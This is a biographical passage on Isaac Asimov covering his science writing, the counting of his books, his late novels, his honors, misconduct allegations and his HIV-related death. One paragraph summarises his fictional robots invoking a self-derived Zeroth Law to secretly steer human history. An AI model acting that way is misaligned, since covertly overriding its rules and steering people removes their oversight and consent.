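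Asimov turned down at least one chance to return to scientific work. In 1959 his friend Arthur Obermayer, who worked on missile defense, recommended him to the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, which invited him to join Obermayer's team. Asimov declined because access to secret information would have limited what he could write. He sent the agency a paper, "On Creativity", about how government projects could get people to think more inventively.

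### The science column and the *Guide*

In November 1958, a few months after his salary stopped, Asimov began a monthly science column in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. He is usually credited with 399 essays, which, at one a month, would have run until January 1992, three months before he died. Doubleday collected the essays in books, starting with *Fact and Fancy* in 1962. The column gave him a regular audience that already knew him from his stories.

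Asimov's most ambitious early work of popular science was *The Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*, an 875-page survey that Basic Books published in October 1960. Leon Svirsky, an editor there, proposed the book and sent him a contract with a $1,500 advance six days after they met. Asimov had never attempted anything so broad and took until July 15 to sign.

That first meeting almost certainly took place in 1959, although some chronologies date it to May 1957. The same chronologies describe Asimov at the time of the meeting as just over a year out of teaching, with eleven nonfiction books published. His paid teaching ended in June 1958, and his numbered list reaches eleven nonfiction titles only in 1959.

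Asimov and Svirsky disagreed about nearly everything. Svirsky chose the title as a tribute to George Bernard Shaw's *The Intelligent Woman's Guide to Socialism and Capitalism*. Asimov thought it sounded condescending and suggested *Everyone's Guide to Science*, but Svirsky refused. When feminists later asked why the book was only for men, Asimov told them that the intelligent man in the title was himself. Svirsky also wanted to cover only the twentieth century, but Asimov ignored him and began each field with the ancient Greeks, or at the latest with Galileo. He arranged the fields from the universe as a whole inward to the human brain.

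Asimov began writing on October 2 and produced between 6,000 and 10,000 words a day without feeling strain. He delivered the first half in late January. A month later Svirsky proposed cutting the book by half to fit it into one volume, and Asimov stopped work two chapters short of the end. He resumed in March, after Basic Books agreed to publish two volumes, and finished in early May. When the proofs arrived, he found that Svirsky had still removed about 30 percent of the text. He put back as much as he could but remained unhappy with the book.

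Reviewers mostly liked *The Intelligent Man's Guide to Science*. The physicist Derek de Solla Price praised it in *Science* and credited Asimov with surveying the whole of modern science. John Pfeiffer, in *The New York Times*, thought Asimov had squeezed in so many topics that parts of the book read like "a listing of developments". Svirsky's cuts may be partly to blame, since connecting passages are easy to remove from a long manuscript. Basic Books published revised editions in 1965, 1972 and 1984, and the last two replaced "Intelligent Man's" in the title with Asimov's name.

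### "The Relativity of Wrong"

The argument with Svirsky over the Greeks was about Asimov's basic method of explanation. He liked to begin with the earliest and simplest version of an idea, show why sensible people believed it, and then go through the corrections in order. A reader who follows the corrections also learns the evidence for the current theory.

He returned several times to the shape of the Earth, as in the children's book *How Did We Find Out the Earth Is Round?* (1973). He wrote his best-known treatment of it, *The Relativity of Wrong*, for the science column, and *The Skeptical Inquirer* printed an abridged version (Asimov, 1989). The essay answers a letter from a student of English literature, who had argued that people in every century think they understand the universe and are always proved wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov replied that people were wrong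 to think the Earth flat and also wrong to think it a sphere, but that considering the two mistakes equal was "wronger than both of them put together."

To compare the mistakes, Asimov asks how far the Earth's surface curves away from flatness over one mile. On a flat Earth the answer is 0. People had decent evidence for this, because plains and still water look level.

Aristotle summarized the evidence against a flat Earth around 350 BC. Some stars drop out of sight as a traveler goes north or south, the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always curved, and ships vanish over the horizon hull first. About a century later, Eratosthenes compared the lengths of shadows at different latitudes and calculated a circumference of 25,000 miles.

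Asimov gives the curvature of a sphere 25,000 miles in circumference as 0.000126 per mile, or 8 inches per mile. If a straight line touches the ground at one point and continues for a mile, the ground at the far end lies about 1/(2*R*) miles below the line, where *R* is the sphere's radius in miles. Here the radius is about 3,980 miles, so the drop is 0.000126 mile. Eight inches in a mile was hard for ancient people to measure, which is why belief in a flat Earth lasted so long. But the drop grows with the square of the distance and reaches about 66 feet after ten miles, so anyone mapping a large region or navigating an ocean must allow for it.

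The idea that the Earth is a sphere also turned out to be wrong. Isaac Newton showed that a rotating planet should bulge at the equator, and surveyors confirmed this in the eighteenth century. The Earth's diameter is 7,927 miles at the equator and 7,900 from pole to pole, a difference of about a third of 1 percent. Asimov therefore wrote that the curvature varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches per mile. He seems to have added a third of 1 percent to 8 inches and subtracted the same amount. A stricter calculation along a north–south line gives a slightly wider range, from about 7.97 to 8.05 inches, but this does not affect his argument.

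In 1958 the satellite *Vanguard I* revealed that the Earth's bulge is slightly larger south of the equator. Newspapers could therefore call the Earth pear-shaped, although the deviation is measured in yards.

| Shape of the Earth | Curvature per mile | Largest change from the shape before |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | |
| Sphere | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| Slightly flattened sphere | 7.973 to 8.027 inches | 0.027 inch |
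| Very slightly pear-shaped | Almost the same | Millionths of an inch |

The second correction is about 300 times smaller than the first, and the third is far smaller still. Any future theory has to agree with the measurements to within a tiny fraction of an inch per mile, so the Earth cannot be a sphere in this century and a cube in the next, as the student's argument would allow.

Asimov thinks most of science works this way. Living things and rocks change so slowly that early observers could reasonably assume they did not change. In his view, even Copernicus was looking for better ways to calculate the motions of the planets, and the old Earth-centered system had lasted because its predictions were fairly good. He concludes that theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete".

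The figures are enough to answer the student, who had treated all errors as equal. The broader conclusion is more doubtful, because two theories can give nearly the same measurements and still describe very different worlds. In Asimov's own example, a flat Earth must either go on forever or have an edge, while a sphere does neither. "Incomplete" fairly describes a sphere that lacks an equatorial bulge, but not a theory that puts the Earth at the center of the planetary system.

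## Some 500 books, the honors and his death: lists, award rolls and obituaries

"The Relativity of Wrong" gave its title to a 1988 collection of Asimov's science columns, which he counted as his 378th book. He had first published his count in *Opus 100* (1969), which contained extracts from his earlier books and a numbered list of all one hundred. *Opus 200* and *Opus 300* continued the list to 1984. Friends regularly asked him for the latest figure, and he complained that they treated him as a slacker if it hadn't changed in two weeks.

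### What counted as a book

John Jenkins, a fan who has reviewed Asimov's books one by one, worked out the rules Asimov used to count them. Asimov counted anything published on its own, including pamphlets and wall charts, and any book made up almost entirely of his own writing, even if someone else had compiled it. He counted an anthology of other people's stories if it took him about as much time as writing a book. He left out omnibus editions, which reprint several books in one volume, except *The Complete Stories, Volume 1* (1990).

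Seiler's list has many odd cases, and its rules usually, but not always, raised the total. Number 423 is a wall chart on the history of mathematics. Number 411 is the short story "Robbie", published separately, although Asimov had already counted it as part of *I, Robot* (number 2) and *The Complete Robot* (number 249). A revised edition could also get a new number, so *The Intelligent Man's Guide to Science* and its successors have four. But *Triangle* (1961), an omnibus of three early novels, has no number, and a set of five small books about dinosaurs has only one.

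The numbers up to 300 are the most reliable, because Asimov printed them himself. According to *Keen-eyed Peerer into the Future*, a page from Jenkins's site, Seiler got several dozen more by writing to Asimov, then estimated the rest with another fan, Rich Hatcher. In the introduction to his list, Seiler instead credits Asimov with every number up to 468, except for a few marked with an asterisk. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the list. An error of a few places would make little difference to the totals.

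### How many books he wrote

Asimov prepared one more official list, of 469 books, for the manuscript of *I. Asimov*. It was supposedly complete in early 1989, but Seiler's numbers reach only 443 by the end of that year. Asimov must have included books still awaiting publication or updated the list later.

Newspapers rounded up the number of Asimov's books when he died. Rothstein (1992), in the *New York Times* obituary *Isaac Asimov, Whose Thoughts and Books Traveled the Universe*, credited him with "nearly 500 books", as did other newspapers. The Howard Gotlieb Archival Research Center, which holds his papers, was more cautious, writing in a chronology in *The Inventory of the Isaac Asimov Collection* that he died with "some 470 books to his credit".

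Later lists are longer. Seiler's has 506 entries, and Jenkins's had 514 in December 2010. Jenkins included the doctoral dissertation, which Asimov never counted. Jenkins also thought five of his own entries were almost certainly mistakes, and he was unsure about four more.

Most of the doubtful titles came out near the end of Asimov's life or after it. He was very ill in his last years, and at some point he stopped counting. Publishers continued several series that carried his name, and it is unclear how much work he did on the last volumes. A children's book about the explorer Henry Hudson credits Elizabeth Kaplan as co-author, but she may have written all of it. The last book Asimov saw in print, *Asimov Laughs Again* (1992), is about number 490 in Jenkins's order, so by Asimov's own counting rules he probably passed 500 only after his death.

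All these totals include books by other writers that Asimov edited. By one classification, 357 of 504 titles are original works and he edited or annotated the other 147, so nearly three in ten were not mainly his own writing.

Steven Cooper made the most thorough count. Big Sky Library's *Steven Cooper* lists his bibliography as a 676-page paperback from April 2020, and a comment in skybrian's online discussion *Tracking down all of Isaac Asimov's books* quotes his results. Cooper reached 538 by counting nearly everything published under Asimov's name. Leaving out books in which Asimov had little or no part reduced the total to 469, which matches the manuscript list only by coincidence. Cooper found that Asimov was mostly or entirely responsible for 316 books, 122 of them for children.

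Asimov therefore wrote somewhat more than 300 books, not the 500 usually credited to him. He edited, annotated or lent his name to the others. Even by Cooper's strictest count, he averaged more than seven books a year from 1950 until his death.

### The pace

The table uses the numbers and dates in Seiler's list. The anthology figures are approximate because they come from the titles and editors' credits in that list.

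| Book | Title | Year | Average per year since the previous row | Anthologies since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Pebble in the Sky* | 1950 | | |
| 100 | *Opus 100* | 1969 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | *Opus 200* | 1979 | 10 | 6 |
| 300 | *Opus 300* | 1984 | 20 | 57 |
| 400 | *Earth: Our Home Base* | 1988 | 25 | 40 |

Anthologies account for almost all of the increase after 1979. Excluding them, Asimov published about nine books a year both in the 1970s and between *Opus 200* and *Opus 300*. Anthologies were quicker to produce because other people had already written the stories and he usually had co-editors, most often Martin H. Greenberg. Their longest series, *Isaac Asimov Presents the Great SF Stories*, began in 1979 with a volume of stories from 1939 and covered every year to 1963. SF Encyclopedia calls many of the anthologies formulaic.

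Short children's books became a more important part of Asimov's output in the late 1980s. He had written them for years, including a long series for Walker whose titles all begin *How Did We Find Out*. Then the publisher Gareth Stevens started a series on astronomy and space, which accounts for 13 of Asimov's books numbered 301 to 400.

Seiler's list has 38 numbered entries for 1989, compared with 32 for the whole of the 1950s. Twelve of the 38 are Gareth Stevens books about space, eight are anthologies and four are single short stories. Asimov still published longer works that year, including the novel *Nemesis* and *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*.

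He clearly enjoyed the milestones. In 1979 he wanted to please both of his favorite publishers, Doubleday and Houghton Mifflin, so he told each that it had his 200th book. According to the Howard Gotlieb Archival Research Center, *Opus 200* and the autobiography *In Memory Yet Green* were both number 200, and there was no number 201. Seiler's list has the autobiography as number 201. There was no *Opus 400*, because *Opus 300* had not sold especially well and Houghton Mifflin did not want another celebration only four years later. Number 400 was an ordinary children's book about the Earth.

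Asimov typed more than 90 words a minute, often worked twelve hours a day and could easily produce 4,000 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Isaac Asimov, Science Fiction Virtuoso, Dies*. He abandoned any piece that needed more than one rewrite because he found it easier to write something new. In Publishers Weekly's *Books by Isaac Asimov and Complete Book Reviews*, a reviewer of a volume of his rejected first drafts wrote of "some 300 books" filled with "reams of slapdash writing" to make the point that he had once taken more care.

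### The return to novels

After he turned to science writing, Asimov published little fiction for years. Only five of his 30th through 100th books are his own fiction. From the mid-1960s he also wrote histories, starting with *The Greeks* (1965), and then two-volume guides to the Bible and Shakespeare. In the 1970s he added limericks and a series of mystery stories about a dining club, the Black Widowers.

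In 1972 he published *The Gods Themselves*, his 121st book. It was his first science-fiction novel since *Fantastic Voyage* and, unlike that book, was entirely his own idea. People obtain energy by exchanging matter with a parallel universe, and the exchange threatens catastrophe. The other universe is inhabited, a notable change for Asimov, who had kept aliens out of his galaxy to avoid arguing with Campbell. SF Encyclopedia finds these aliens considerably more interesting than the human characters and judges the novel his best single work.

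Asimov did not return to writing novels regularly after *The Gods Themselves*. *Foundation's Edge* (1982), his 262nd book, came ten years and 140 books later. In between he published a good deal of short fiction, including "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), about a robot that wants to become human. He also helped found *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* in 1977. It was the first successful new American science-fiction magazine since 1950, and the use of his name in the title shows how well known he was, even though he had written so little science fiction for two decades.

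From 1982 he averaged nearly a novel a year. Most of these books joined the robot stories and the Foundation series into a single history. The original Foundation stories contain no robots, so Asimov had the robots work in secret. In the later novels, some robots reason that if they must not let a human being come to harm, they have an even stronger duty to protect humanity as a whole. They call this the Zeroth Law, because it ranks above the First. Following it, they guide human history for thousands of years, and the Galactic Empire and even Hari Seldon's career turn out to be results of their plan.

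The late novels were longer than his earlier ones and sold extremely well. Some readers found them slow, and *SF Encyclopedia* complains that the characters do little but talk. The robots' plan also weakens the original series, in which Seldon seemed to be a human genius acting alone. *Foundation's Edge* won a Hugo, but it was the first new Foundation book in almost thirty years, and the voters may have been rewarding the series as much as the novel.

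### Honors

Asimov received honors for explaining science and for writing science fiction, but no major ones for laboratory research. In 1965 the American Chemical Society gave him its James T. Grady Award for interpreting chemistry to the public. In 1967 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and Westinghouse gave him a prize for science writing.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society of scholars and artists, also elected him. Its own page gives the year as 1965 and is more reliable than some other accounts, which say 1963. The Academy recorded his affiliation as Boston University School of Medicine, which had stopped paying him seven years earlier, but listed him under Literature rather than a science.

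Science-fiction readers and writers honored him more often. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugo Awards, and professional writers vote for the Nebulas. His first Hugo, in 1963, was a special award that credited his science column with "adding science to science fiction". In 1966 the Foundation trilogy won a one-time Hugo for the best series ever. *The Gods Themselves* won both a Hugo and a Nebula in 1973, and "The Bicentennial Man" won both in 1977. *Foundation's Edge* won a Hugo in 1983, bringing the total in his lifetime to five Hugos and two Nebulas.

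The Los Angeles Times obituary lists six Hugos for Asimov, including one in 1963 for distinguished contributions and another in 1966 for his science articles. SF Encyclopedia and the Howard Gotlieb Archival Research Center both date the award for his science column to 1963, so the newspaper probably counted that award twice. In 1987 the Science Fiction Writers of America made him a Grand Master, an honor for a whole career.

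The American Humanist Association, which promotes ethics without religion, named him Humanist of the Year in 1984. He was its honorary president from 1985 until he died, when the novelist Kurt Vonnegut succeeded him.

Several honors came after his death. "Gold", a story from the September 1991 *Analog*, won a Hugo in 1992. *I. Asimov* won the 1995 Hugo for nonfiction. The Science Fiction Hall of Fame inducted him in 1997. Convention members have also given him Retro Hugos, awards for work from years when no Hugos were given.

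People who knew Asimov described him groping women at science-fiction conventions and elsewhere. Edward Ferman, who edited the magazine that ran Asimov's science column, recalled that when Ferman introduced his date, Asimov "shook her left breast" instead of her hand. Alec Nevala-Lee concluded that many such encounters were clearly non-consensual and helped make science fiction unwelcoming to women. Asimov still received honors during his lifetime, but his behavior has since damaged his reputation.

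### His death and the HIV disclosure

Asimov had a heart attack in 1977 and triple bypass surgery in December 1983. He still published ten or more books in most of the following years. When an interviewer asked what he would do if he had only six months to live, he answered, "Type faster!" Early in 1992 he announced that a prostate operation had slowed him down, and he suspended his science column.

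Asimov died at New York University Hospital on April 6, 1992, at 72. Rothstein, the Los Angeles Times and Deseret News' *Science fiction writer Isaac Asimov dies* all gave the cause as heart and kidney failure. All three relied on his brother Stanley, a vice president of the newspaper *Newsday*, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the cause.

The obituaries gave an incomplete cause of death. In 2002 Asimov's widow, Janet, disclosed in *It's Been a Good Life*, a one-volume selection from his autobiographical writing, that he had died of complications of HIV. She said he had contracted the virus from a blood transfusion during his 1983 bypass operation. This is plausible, since blood banks had no test for HIV until 1985.

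*Locus*, a magazine about science fiction, then reported that Asimov had wanted to reveal his illness but that his wife had talked him out of it. Janet Asimov (2002) denied this in a letter to the magazine. She wrote that when he developed symptoms a few years after the operation, she read medical journals and asked for an HIV test, but his internist and cardiologist told her she was wrong. Doctors tested him only when he was seriously ill and in the hospital for surgery on infected heart valves. They then canceled that surgery and told the couple to keep the diagnosis secret. She argued with them privately, but they got their way, even after he died. By 2002 those doctors were dead too. When Prometheus Books asked her to prepare the book, she and Asimov's daughter, Robyn, decided to make the diagnosis public.

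The family had also feared that prejudice against people with AIDS would extend to them. In the book's epilogue, Janet Asimov wrote that publicity about the tennis player Arthur Ashe also made it harder to reveal her husband's illness. Ashe had announced two days after Asimov's death that he had HIV, also probably from a transfusion after heart surgery in 1983.

Armstrong (2002) found this odd in *Asimov As He Was*, written for POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. His doubt is reasonable, since a second famous patient with such a similar history might have made the news easier to break. But reporters had forced Ashe's announcement by preparing to publish the story themselves, and a newly bereaved family could well have wanted to avoid the same attention.

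Her account of the doctors' advice is consistent in the letter and the epilogue, though no doctor's account is available to compare with it. What Asimov wanted is less clear. In the letter she rejected the claim that she had talked him out of speaking publicly, but didn't say whether he had wanted to. In the epilogue she wrote only that the doctors advised against it and "Isaac went along with them."
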